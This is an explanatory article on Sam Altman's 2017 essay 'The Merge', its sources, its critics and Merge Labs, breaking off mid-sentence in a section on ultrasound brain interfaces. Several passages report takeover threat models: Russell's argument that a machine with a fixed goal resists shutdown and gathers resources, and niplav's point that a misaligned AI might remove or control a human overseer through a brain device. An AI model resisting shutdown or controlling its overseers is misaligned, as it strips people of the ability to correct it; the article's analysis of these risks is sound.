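# Sam Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge"

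## Where the idea came from, 2014 to 2017

*The Merge* is a short essay from December 2017 in which Sam Altman wrote that humans and machines had begun to merge, and that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups, and a co-founder of OpenAI, which was still a small non-profit AI laboratory. Journalists and critics still quote the essay because Altman now runs OpenAI and because he wrote plainly, early on, about where he thought the technology would take people. The Debrief quoted it when covering Merge Labs, Altman's later brain-interface company, and The Nation quoted it in July 2026.

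Altman uses "the merge" to mean any way that people and AI come together, from wires in the brain to a close attachment to a chatbot. One way is through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it, with or without surgery. Simple ones already exist, such as the cochlear implant, which turns sound into signals that a deaf person's nervous system can use. Mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into software, is hypothetical.

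Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in the 1960s. He reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The singularity is the point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge saw the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as its essence. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would then have to discard their existing models of the world. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word for a coming period of very rapid change, which *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking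 and technology.

The idea of merging appeared in writing about the singularity long before Altman took it up. Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise, one of which was an interface between person and computer so intimate that the user would count as superhuman. He suspected this would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because the human brain had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems. Kurzweil treated the merger as the singularity itself rather than a way to reach it. Altman and Elon Musk came to the idea because they worried about what machines might do to people who stayed separate from them.

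### The threat, and a list of rules

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and later founded OpenAI with Altman and others, expressed the worry in a tweet on 3 August 2014, which Arena's *The Silicon Man* reproduces: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this looked more and more probable. A boot loader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts, hands over control and is then no longer needed. Altman used almost the same phrase in *The Merge* three years later, without mentioning Musk.

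Altman set out his own fears in two blog posts in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI, his term for superintelligence) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

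Altman argued that a machine could wipe out humanity while caring very little about it either way, much as people kill bacteria by washing their hands without bearing them any ill will. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function", some quantity to maximise, and Altman had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often do this in ways nobody predicted. For most goals, a machine could use resources that people are now using, and a few goals, such as self-preservation, might be easier to reach with no people around. Researchers now use the word "alignment" for getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

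Altman also made an evolutionary argument in 2015, which bears more directly on *The Merge* because the later essay depends on the same picture of humans and machines as rival species. He wrote that someone would probably give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing, and that even if nobody did, a program might adopt that goal as a step towards another one. Humans might then no longer be the fittest species, and might disappear. Altman granted that in a sense this would be "the system working as designed", but as a human he felt that people should fight it.

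He would not say when any of this might happen. He wrote that programs and computing power were both improving exponentially and that self-improving software would add another exponential, so progress could look slow and then suddenly become very fast. He added in parentheses that the change could instead be so gradual that people would barely perceive it. Two years later, gradual change became his main account of how the merge was happening. He also wrote that surviving SMI might not be possible. The first post does not mention merging.

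The second post was about what governments should do. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) places it in the first week of March. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the United States, and every other government, to regulate the development of SMI. He thought Washington would need a new agency for the job, because it had lost the trust of the technology industry. His proposals, in his order, were these:

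1. Watch for groups anywhere that are training an SMI or getting help from one, and have companies show regulators at intervals what their systems can do, though not how they do it.
2. Beyond a certain checkpoint, require safeguards against accidents, such as computers with no network connection, human intervention at each round of self-improvement, and outside review of parts of the code.
3. Build rules into the first SMI: it must cause humanity no direct or indirect harm, it should detect other SMIs in development but do nothing about them, and otherwise it must have no effect on the world.
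4. Give plenty of research money to groups that comply, especially those working on safety.
5. Work out a longer-term framework for a safe and happy life alongside SMI.

Merging appears under the fifth. Altman wrote that the most optimistic version of that future seemed to be some form of "the human/machine merge", and that nobody had to figure it out yet. The quotation marks are his, which suggests he was borrowing an existing phrase. Further down, he named uploading as another possible benefit, since machine intelligence might help people work out how to live forever in computers. He also wondered whether SMI could in some way be a descendant of humanity.

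Altman's March 2015 post mentioned the merge only in a single clause at the end of a programme of regulation. He expected the programme's safeguards to catch little beyond accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link, and he wrote that nobody yet knew how to implement the built-in rules. If the safeguards fail and the rules cannot be written, merging people with machines looks more attractive. Altman did not draw that inference in the post, but it would help explain his next public statements on the subject.

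### "The merge has begun"

By the autumn of 2016 Altman and Musk were both describing a merge as the best outcome they could see. Musk did so in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016), an interview that Altman conducted for Y Combinator and published on 15 September. Musk said he was making a prediction, not a recommendation. He thought the best available outcome had two parts. The first was to spread AI widely so that no company or dictator could control it, which he gave as his reason for creating OpenAI. The second was a fast connection between AI and the human cortex. With both in place, and open to anyone who wanted it, people would not have to fear an AI dictator "because we are the AI, collectively". Altman said little in this part of the interview beyond agreeing that humans are very slow.

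A few weeks later Altman gave his own version in a New Yorker profile by the journalist Tad Friend, published in the issue of 10 October 2016 as "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile article of 2026, quotes his remarks at length. Altman told Friend that "the merge has begun" and that it was "our best scenario". He said any future without a merge would bring conflict, in which either people would enslave the AI or the AI would enslave people. He described uploading human brains into the cloud as the "full-on-crazy" form of merging, and said, "I'd love that." He also said people needed to "level up" because their descendants would either conquer the galaxy or end consciousness in the universe.

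The 2015 post had placed the merge in the distant future. In the interview, Altman placed it in the present and gave a reason for wanting it: two separate parties would fight until one had enslaved the other. *The Merge* gives the same reason in milder words, without mentioning enslavement or uploading. The forms of merging it names are electrodes in the brain and friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig's critic uses the interview to infer what the essay must really mean. That may be a fair guess about Altman's hopes, but the evidence for it is a remark he made to a journalist fourteen months earlier, in which he called uploading the extreme case.

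### Musk builds a company on it

Musk acted on his version of the idea by founding Neuralink, a company that develops brain implants, with a group of scientists and engineers in 2016. It registered in California that July as a "medical research" business. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 27 March 2017, and Fortune's *Elon Musk's New Startup Wants to Merge Human Brains With Computers* (2017) relayed it the same day. Musk confirmed the company's name within hours, as NPR's *Elon Musk seen targeting human computer link in new venture* (2017) reported, and promised details on Wait But Why, a blog of long illustrated explainers by the writer Tim Urban.

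Urban's post, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, has the fullest statement of Musk's reasoning. It starts from the claim that people are partly merged already, since phones, email and applications work as a digital extension of the self. But people think much faster than they can speak or type with two thumbs, so a computer receives almost no signal from them. Musk argued that an AI held back by such a slow partner will go on by itself, and that the more separate it becomes, "the more likely it is to turn on us". With a fast enough link, it would no longer be separate. Musk compared the result to the existing brain, where the cortex, which does the reasoning, works well enough with the older limbic system, the seat of hunger and fear. AI would be a third layer, and its ideas would feel like one's own. People who did not merge would at best become something like house cats, which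 Musk called a good outcome.

Urban objected that even with a whole-brain interface, a computer would still think vastly faster than its human partner. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". A larger problem is that a faster link does not settle whose goals win when the person and the computer disagree, and Musk's own fear was of AIs whose aims run against human interests. His comparison with the cortex and the limbic system assumes the friendly relationship that he needs to show. His other safeguard, spreading AI among billions of people so that they can check one another, does not depend on implants.

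Musk also told Urban that superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface, and that genetic enhancement was too slow to help because a child takes twenty years to grow up. He thought people without disabilities would be able to use such a device in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and how well it worked in disabled patients. By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 people in its trials, and its first product was for people with paralysis.

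Altman and Musk probably both drew the idea of the merge from the same talk in Silicon Valley. The boot loader phrase and the interview of September 2016 suggest that Altman got it from Musk, but Altman had written of "the human/machine merge" in March 2015, more than a year before that interview. *The Merge* opens by describing the date of the merge as a popular topic of conversation in Silicon Valley, with most guesses falling between 2025 and 2075. The two men also wanted somewhat different things from the idea. Musk wanted to speed up the slow connection between brain and computer, and had a company to do it. Altman was willing to count a merge that needed no device, so he could say that it had already begun a few years earlier.

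Altman wrote the essay at the invitation of the blogging platform Medium, where it appeared in a publication called Words That Matter. He then cross-posted it to his blog "for consistency". The essay is dated 7 December 2017, a little over eight months after Neuralink became publicly known. It is well under a thousand words long, including a footnote about his addiction to the internet.

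## The essay's argument, step by step

Altman's blog post *The Merge* argues that people and machines have started to merge, slowly enough that few notice, and that nobody can stop the technologies behind it. If humans and AI stay separate, it says, they will come into conflict over which of them is dominant. It concludes that people should work out how to merge well, and that the whole world should start on that now. This conclusion depends most on the claim about conflict, which Altman covers in two sentences.

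### Has it begun?

The essay opens with other people's guesses about when the merge will happen, which range from 2025 to 2075. Altman gives no date himself, but writes near the end that the merge will probably come sooner than most people think. Such guesses often extrapolate from computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the capacity of one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023, and the capacity of all human brains together around 2049.

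Altman suggests that people dropped the word "singularity" partly because it implies a single moment, whereas the merge now looks gradual. If it is gradual, it has no arrival date, and nobody can check forecasts that name a single year. Altman thinks the merge began a few years before he wrote the essay. He says that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He adds that no one person understands the algorithms any longer, and that he has found them very hard to resist. He calls this phase "co-evolution", in which the AIs change people, people improve the AIs, and AI running on more powerful computers works out how to build better chips.

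Alex Hudson, who blogs about technology, replied the same day. He called the essay thoughtful but was fairly sure the merge had not started. He also questioned the vocabulary, because the singularity was a theory about machines, whereas Altman's merge involves human intelligence speeding up too. That assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

Hudson then went through Altman's signs of the merge. He agreed that social media polarises people, but he also blamed television news for giving airtime to politicians whose views would have repelled viewers a couple of decades earlier. He said that opposition to action on climate change has grown along with the evidence that the climate is changing. He traced some of this to a wider problem, which is that people have learned that absolute proof does not exist without getting any better at reasoning about probability and risk. Hudson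 saw these as long-standing problems, some of which technology was making worse in unclear ways, and not as evidence of a merge.

Relying on a tool did not count as merging either. A laser measures a gap more accurately than a tape, and many adults trust a calculator with sums they could not do by hand. Hudson wrote that if tool use is enough, the merge has already started in crows, which also use tools.

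He did accept that computing was accelerating in an unprecedented way. His examples were Bitcoin, a piece of mathematics that had come to consume a measurable amount of the world's energy within a few years, and software that had learned grandmaster-level chess in hours from the rules alone. The sign he would accept was technical progress without human involvement. The new lines of play that the Alpha programs had found in Go and chess were a small example. He did not count mathematics, because exhaustive machine searches had settled a couple of theorems without speeding up the field. He would look next for AI that discovered new materials or chemicals, software that got more out of existing chips by optimising itself, and machines that designed their own manufacturing methods. A true general AI would make this list irrelevant, and it might be one year away or a thousand.

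Hudson's point about tools is a good one, since Altman's evidence would also show that people had merged with newspapers. But Hudson's own test is flawed, because progress without people in the loop is a sign that machines are pulling ahead, which is the outcome Altman hopes a merge will prevent. AI now writes a great deal of software, though in 2017 Hudson thought it had little to offer there. This is evidence of how capable machines have become, but very weak evidence on whether people have merged with them.

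Altman's footnote is harder to reconcile with his argument, because the one merge he can point to hurt him and he made a real effort to escape it. He writes that he lost his attention span to the internet, and that he was angry and unhappy more often but channelled less of that into useful change. He calls "attention hacking" the sugar epidemic of this generation, and says his friends' young children do not know an attention span is something to miss.

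The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, explains how such harm can come about without anyone intending it. Designers set a feed's algorithm to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people what they already like, but changing what they like works better, because predictable users are easier to serve and people with extreme views tend to be more predictable. Russell also blames these systems for a resurgence of fascism, a claim that needs far more evidence than this mechanism. On his account, though, the feeds are an early failure of alignment. They attach people closely to machines without giving the two the common purpose that Altman needs from the merge.

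### What nobody can stop

Altman writes that the process "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. He expects superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces to arrive unless people destroy themselves first. He attributes disbelief to arrogance and a lack of imagination. In his view, people base their self-worth on their intelligence, so they like to think it is unique, when it may be only slightly greater than that of other animals. He suggests that an AI might think the same about its own intelligence and find the differences between humans and bonobos barely worth discussing.

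This holds up well as an argument that superhuman AI is possible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell asks what evidence could possibly show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. In his book, he warns doubters with the example of Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, who dismissed atomic power as moonshine on 11 September 1933. The next day, Leo Szilard read a report of the remark, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

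But possible things do not always happen, and "eventually" does not establish which will come first. If superhuman AI arrives decades before good brain interfaces, people will not have the interfaces when they need them. Societies have also slowed a working technology, nuclear power. Russell notes that from 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year as it had just before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and Italy gave up nuclear power altogether. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* describes Altman's essay as an influential example of writing about the near future in terms of fate. That seems right, and the physics does not support so strong a claim.

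### The conflict premise

Altman gives one reason for thinking a merge is the best case. He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He had made this claim, here called the "conflict premise", in harsher terms in the 2016 interview. He writes that everyone should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

The premise is a conditional, and as such it is close to a truism. The argument depends on whether AI will want dominance, and Altman never argues that it will. He treats AI as a species and assumes that species compete. Others have made the same comparison. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes his fears about superintelligence as evolutionary in their simplest form. But evolution made animals compete for food and mates over millions of years,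 and AI has no such ancestry. The psychologist Steven Pinker accuses people who fear an AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, said that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in.

Russell quotes both men to disagree with them, and his reply defends the conflict premise better than anything in the essay. He argues that a machine can seek power without any desire for power itself. A machine with any fixed objective, even fetching coffee, will fail if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Self-preservation, acquiring resources and, in the extreme case, taking over the world all follow as subgoals. Altman had made a similar argument in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and *The Merge* is weaker without it. Russell's argument also describes a different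 kind of conflict, in which people obstruct the machine's objective rather than compete with it for rank.

Russell's argument is about machines that are very good at pursuing a fixed objective, and he thinks people should stop building them. In his alternative, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because someone would do that only to stop it from doing something they did not want, which would also defeat the machine's own aim. It values its own existence only where that is useful to people. It would not compete for dominance, so the conflict premise would not apply to it, whether or not anyone merged with it.

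Such a machine would be hard to build. People often fail to choose what they prefer, so their behaviour is unreliable evidence, and the machine must also weigh the preferences of billions of people who disagree. Russell wrote in 2019 that his plan would mean steering AI in "a radically new direction", which concedes that the field was heading elsewhere. Still, his plan is a third possibility, and Altman considers only conflict or a merge. Although Altman had worried in 2015 about developers giving programs the wrong fitness function, he does not consider in *The Merge* that they might give them a better one.

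Altman's argument also doesn't account for genetically enhanced people. He mentions them in his first paragraph as a species that might surpass ordinary humans, and he later writes that genetic enhancement is going to happen. By his own logic, they would also be rivals for dominance, and connecting brains to computers with electrodes would not resolve that conflict.

### Would joining remove the conflict?

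If AI does turn out to want dominance, Altman's remedy is a merge, through either electrodes or friendship with a chatbot. These two versions have almost nothing in common. An electrode changes the connection between a brain and a computer, while a friendship leaves two separate parties and prevents conflict only if the chatbot's aims are good. Truthdig's critic doubts that a friendship counts as merging at all. Altman's experience with the internet also suggests that people can become very attached to a system whose objective does them no good.

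Critics have written more about electrodes, although the two best-known, Bostrom and Russell, were discussing the general idea and not this essay. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, three years before the essay, and Russell was answering Kurzweil and Musk.

Bostrom thought it unlikely that healthy people would widely use implants any time soon. The surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, naming colours and verbal memory. A severely disabled patient might accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a large gain in return, and a screen and keyboard already provide most of the benefits more safely and cheaply. The retina can transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, which the visual cortex then interprets. Sending the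 brain more data would hardly speed up thought unless engineers also upgraded the rest of the brain. A device that did all that would itself be a human-level AI, and Bostrom remarks that it could just as well sit outside the skull. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the book, adds that he doubted one brain could simply download from another, because each represents concepts in its own way.

The case has weaknesses. The retina figure concerns input to the brain, whereas Musk had complained about how slowly people get their thoughts out. Russell is more hopeful about the engineering because the brain learns to move a robot arm or interpret a cochlear implant without anyone first having to decipher its neural code. *AI as IA* (2025) also blurs Bostrom's line between treatment and enhancement, since a paralysed patient who controls a device by thought has gained an ability that healthy people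 lack. Even so, recent optimism is often about medicine. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), a paper from MIT, predicts that neural interfaces will be one of AI's most transformative uses within a decade. The uses it describes are restoring communication to people who cannot speak, giving people who cannot move some control of their surroundings, and adjusting brain stimulation as a patient's condition changes.

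Russell doubts that merging is the best future available, whether or not it is technically feasible. If people need brain surgery merely to survive a threat from their own technology, he writes, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". An advocate of merging could answer that it is too late to undo the mistake, if it was one, but this depends on Altman's claim that nobody can stop the process.

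None of this settles whose goals would win, which Musk's plan also left open. The blogger niplav points out in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that Bostrom's chapter covers whether implants could produce a superintelligence, but not whether the result would be safe. niplav searched for a clear account of how merging would make AI go well and found none. A person with an implant might conceivably rate possible outcomes for the AI to aim at, or follow its reasoning in real time and notice a bad plan. But someone at a keyboard can do much the same, so the implant mostly adds speed. If it makes a human supervisor twice as effective, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. An AI with conflicting goals would also have a reason to remove the person who can interfere with it, and a device that writes to the brain might let it control that person. niplav concludes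 that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or does not maximise a goal.

Russell similarly argues that teams of people and machines fail if their members' objectives are at odds. Altman's "one team" therefore describes aligned AI. Developers who knew how to build aligned AI would have removed the conflict before connecting people to it, but without that knowledge they would be connecting people to something dangerous.

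Another reason to merge is to avoid becoming useless, a worry that would remain even if AI were aligned. *AI as IA* presents the standard case that AI will make people obsolete unless they augment themselves by merging with it. But niplav argues that once AI passes human ability, the person becomes the bottleneck, and an AI working alone may outcompete the pair. The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won’t stop the rise of the robots* raised a similar doubt in reply to Musk. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) prefers adding to the brain over replacing parts of it, because the skull limits how far replacements can grow. But the human share shrinks as the addition grows. Kurzweil, in a passage that Russell quotes, expects the non-biological part of a merged mind to become so capable that it can fully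 simulate and understand the biological part.

Altman writes that people will be the first species to design its own descendants, and he leaves readers with a choice. People can be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or they can work out what a successful merge looks like. These outcomes could overlap, because a merge might leave the human part as a small component of something else. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people may lose their identity by enhancing their brains, in which case the person who chose to merge would no longer exist to benefit from it.

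### How fast, and who steers

Altman expects all this soon because computer hardware and the number of smart people working on AI are both growing exponentially. "Double exponential functions get away from you fast," he writes. Double exponentials do grow very fast, but multiplying two exponentials produces only another ordinary exponential.

If computing power and the number of researchers both double every year, and progress is the product of the two, then after t years progress has grown by a factor of 2^t × 2^t, or 4^t. After five years it is 1,024 times the starting level. This is still a single exponential, quadrupling every year. In a double exponential, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2^(2^t).

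| Years | Two yearly doublings multiplied, 4^t | Double exponential, 2^(2^t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 |
| 4 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,294,967,296 |

The curves meet after one year and again after two, so someone with only those figures could not tell which one they were on.

People also use "double exponential" more loosely, for any growth whose rate is itself rising. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* defines it strictly, as exponential growth whose rate also grows exponentially. Elsewhere, Kurzweil gives the example of computing, whose price-performance took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and later only one. He adds that the number of chips was growing exponentially along with the power of each chip, which is close to Altman's usage.

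The appendix to his book shows what else the strict version requires. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. More knowledge gives better computers, which add to knowledge faster, so W grows at a rate proportional to itself: dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant. This makes W an ordinary exponential. Now suppose N, the resources that people put into computing, also grows exponentially, and W grows at a rate proportional to both N and W: dW/dt = cNW. The growth rate of W is now cN, which rises exponentially, so W becomes a double exponential. Altman's essay includes a feedback loop of this kind, in which AI works out how to build better chips, but he does not use it to explain the speed. Altman's two inputs also could not keep growing like this for long. A field of 10,000 researchers that doubled every year would outnumber the world's population within twenty years.

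Altman's case for hurrying does not need the double exponential, since 4^t is fast enough. He ends by asking the whole world to take the subject much more seriously, because worldwide coordination is slow and "we need it for this". If the purpose of coordinating is to steer the process, this is consistent with his statement that it probably cannot be stopped. On that reading, people cannot choose whether superhuman AI arrives, but they can affect what it is like and whether they fade out or merge successfully. Russell also writes about steering, and he has a good argument for starting early. The right time to start depends on how long the preparations take, so if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act.

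Steering on that scale would still take a lot of power. Governments that could agree on how people should merge with machines, and make every laboratory comply, could presumably also agree to wait. Steering may be easier than waiting, since companies could keep selling AI, and Russell sees strong economic incentives to build systems that defer to people. Altman does not make this argument or say what the world should agree on, although he had published a five-part programme for governments in March 2015.

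## The merge in Altman's later essays and in Merge Labs, 2018 to early 2026

After *The Merge*, Altman still expected people to merge with machines, but he gradually stopped saying that they had to. By 2025 he no longer warned that people and machines would otherwise fight for dominance, and he described brain interfaces as something some people would choose. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company he had co-founded to build such interfaces, and gave a reason for investing that has little to do with the essay's reason for merging.

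At first Altman seemed to be moving the other way. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2018 that he was one of 25 people who had each paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to Nectome, a Y Combinator-backed start-up. Nectome hoped to embalm brains so well that later technology could recover their memories, and the procedure would kill the customer. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," Altman told the magazine. He said this only three months after the essay appeared, so it gives some support to Truthdig's reading. But a refundable deposit is a small commitment, and it concerned his own brain rather than the future of the species.

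### From rivals to tools

Altman's essays of early 2025 treat AI mainly as a tool that people direct. Neither *Reflections*, from January, nor *Three Observations*, from February, mentions merging, although both are about where AI is taking people. *Three Observations* describes AI agents as "virtual co-workers" that will need a lot of human supervision. It calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can handle complex problems at human level in many fields, "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness". The danger Altman describes there is that authoritarian governments will use AI to control their populations through mass surveillance, whereas in 2016 he had worried that AI itself would enslave people.

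He did keep one word from *The Merge*, "co-evolution". In 2017 it meant that AIs change people, who then improve the AIs. In the 2025 essays it is part of his case for releasing OpenAI's products early, which he argues gives society and the technology time to "co-evolve". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) had already used the word in this sense. The two uses are compatible, but the newer one assumes that people can adapt about as fast as companies release products. In his 2017 footnote about his lost attention span, Altman described being unable to adapt that fast himself.

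The essays also became more optimistic. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), Altman predicted "massive prosperity" and superintelligence in "a few thousand days", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) reported.

### *The Gentle Singularity*

Altman returns to the merge in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025. The title refers to his claim that the singularity is already under way and feels less strange than people expected. The essay keeps the gradual pace of the 2017 essay but changes nearly everything else.

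| | *The Merge* (2017) | *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Gradual, but driven by growth that can "get away from you fast" | "The merge happens slowly", along "one smooth curve" |
| Who joins | Everyone, ideally, as "one team" | Some people, who decide to "plug in" |
| Main danger | Two species that both want to be dominant | Misaligned AI, and superintelligence in too few hands |
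| Social media feeds | A sign that the merge has begun | An example of misaligned AI |
| Remedy | A successful merge, with worldwide coordination | Alignment, then cheap and widely available superintelligence |

The essay drops the premise of conflict, along with the rival species and the biological bootloader. Altman does not explain why. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that the head of a company with hundreds of millions of users should not write about a conflict between those users and its product.

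In 2017, Altman presented the merge as a way for people to survive the arrival of superhuman AI. In his 2025 account, which drops the conflict premise, the AI comes first, and "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" are among the discoveries he imagines following from it by 2035. He no longer relies on the interfaces for protection, so it doesn't matter if they arrive too late to provide it. He can also be relaxed about people who decline to plug in, whom he would have to see as the losing side in a fight if he still believed the premise.

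Alignment now has the role in Altman's thinking that the merge had in 2017. His plan begins with finding a way to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. Developers would then focus on making superintelligence cheap and keeping it from becoming too concentrated in any person, company or country. The first step is much closer to Russell's ideas than to anything in *The Merge*, and it is an improvement because it deals with the AI's goals directly instead of hoping that closeness to humans will fix them. The second step resembles Musk's 2016 proposal to spread AI widely.

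Altman does not explain how anyone could provide the guarantee, though, and OpenAI was not following the plan's order. He writes that hundreds of millions of people already rely on ChatGPT every day, and that a small misalignment multiplied by that many users could do a great deal of harm. Wide distribution had therefore begun while alignment was still unsolved. OpenAI's defence, given in *Reflections*, is that gradual release is the best way to learn how to make AI safe. That argument is reasonable for systems whose mistakes people can notice and correct, but weaker for superintelligence.

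Altman now treats social media feeds as a failure of alignment, as Russell did in 2019. Altman says the algorithms keep people scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides what they want in the long term.

Sixteen weeks later, OpenAI launched its own feed, Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. In his launch post, Altman admitted to "trepidation" about how addictive it could become. He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better, and that OpenAI would change or close the service if they did not. This test is a sensible way to measure long-term preference, if someone carries it out. But in the same post Altman wrote that if a user truly wants to "doom scroll and be angry, then ok". A feed that gives users what they ask for in the moment can fail them in the way he had described in June.

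### Who founded Merge Labs, and who paid

By then Altman was helping to set up a company named after the merge. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that he was on the founding team of Merge Labs but would not invest, and that the company was seeking an $850 million valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). In October, Buntz's *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (2025) relayed a report that Altman had recruited Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech engineer who works on ultrasound.

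Merge Labs launched publicly on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell of the games company Valve. OpenAI's share was unknown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*.

Merge Labs has six co-founders. Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman are the scientists. Aflalo and Norman also co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that builds ultrasound devices for the brain. Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Altman come from the business side and knew one another through World, an identity-verification project that Blania runs and Altman has backed. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, based on interviews with every founder except Altman, traces the company partly to an introduction between Altman and Norman around September 2024.

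Altman therefore runs a company that invested in another company he co-founded. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists him as a co-founder "in a personal capacity", meaning that he was not representing OpenAI at Merge Labs. This creates a conflict of interest, because he has a personal stake in how OpenAI treats the start-up. He reportedly would not invest in Merge Labs, but that reduces the conflict only slightly, because founders usually receive shares without buying them. OpenAI's announcement does not say whether Altman holds any shares, who approved the investment or whether he took part in the decision.

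Politicians later asked about Altman's conflicts of interest more generally. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to him about reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a fusion company into which he had put $375 million of his own money. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. Comer gave Altman until 22 May to provide OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and a briefing on the audit committee that its board had reportedly set up to review such cases. The letter does not mention Merge Labs, but the same policies would presumably apply to it.

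Bloomberg's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reported that state attorneys general made a related request that month, asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to check that OpenAI's filings disclose conflicts of interest and executives' transactions. OpenAI did not immediately comment.

### A better keyboard

OpenAI's reason for investing is that brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) would make computers easier to use. In its announcement, OpenAI argues that technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent", so BCIs would be a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. The announcement does not use the word "conflict" or mention the survival of humanity.

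Altman had been thinking about new computer interfaces for years. When OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, he wrote that it was part of a new trend in computer interfaces, in which people say what they want and the computer does it. In May 2024 he called the voice mode of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, the best computer interface he had ever used. A device that reads intentions from the brain would be the next step after typing and talking.

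This reason is easier to defend than the one in *The Merge* because it requires no theory about what goals AI will have, but it also justifies much less. A better interface is worth having if it is safe and cheap, but that doesn't make it humanity's best-case scenario. It also doesn't make the AI more likely to do what the person intends. OpenAI expects the signals to be "limited and noisy" and plans to use AI to interpret them. The less information the signals carry, the more the AI has to guess, so users might find it hard to tell their own intentions from the model's suggestions.

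The people behind Merge Labs have grander motives. Blania told Core Memory that he had become convinced such a device was "equally important as AGI itself", because it would let people use very capable AI to become more imaginative and understand more. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) described a belief in Silicon Valley that advanced AI may leave people willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. That compulsion comes from having to keep up, so it reflects the worry about becoming useless rather than the one about war between species.

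### Reading the brain with sound

Most implanted BCIs, including Neuralink's, use electrodes. When a neuron fires, it produces a small electrical signal that a nearby electrode can detect within milliseconds. But an electrode detects only the neurons near it, so surgeons place the implant where a patient needs it, such as the motor cortex for moving a cursor or a speech area for talking. Today's devices reach only a few millimetres into the brain, and going deeper risks more damage and scar tissue, which weakens the signal over time.

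Ultrasound can cover far more of the brain, but it measures neurons indirectly. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), by a company working on a similar device, explains the usual method:

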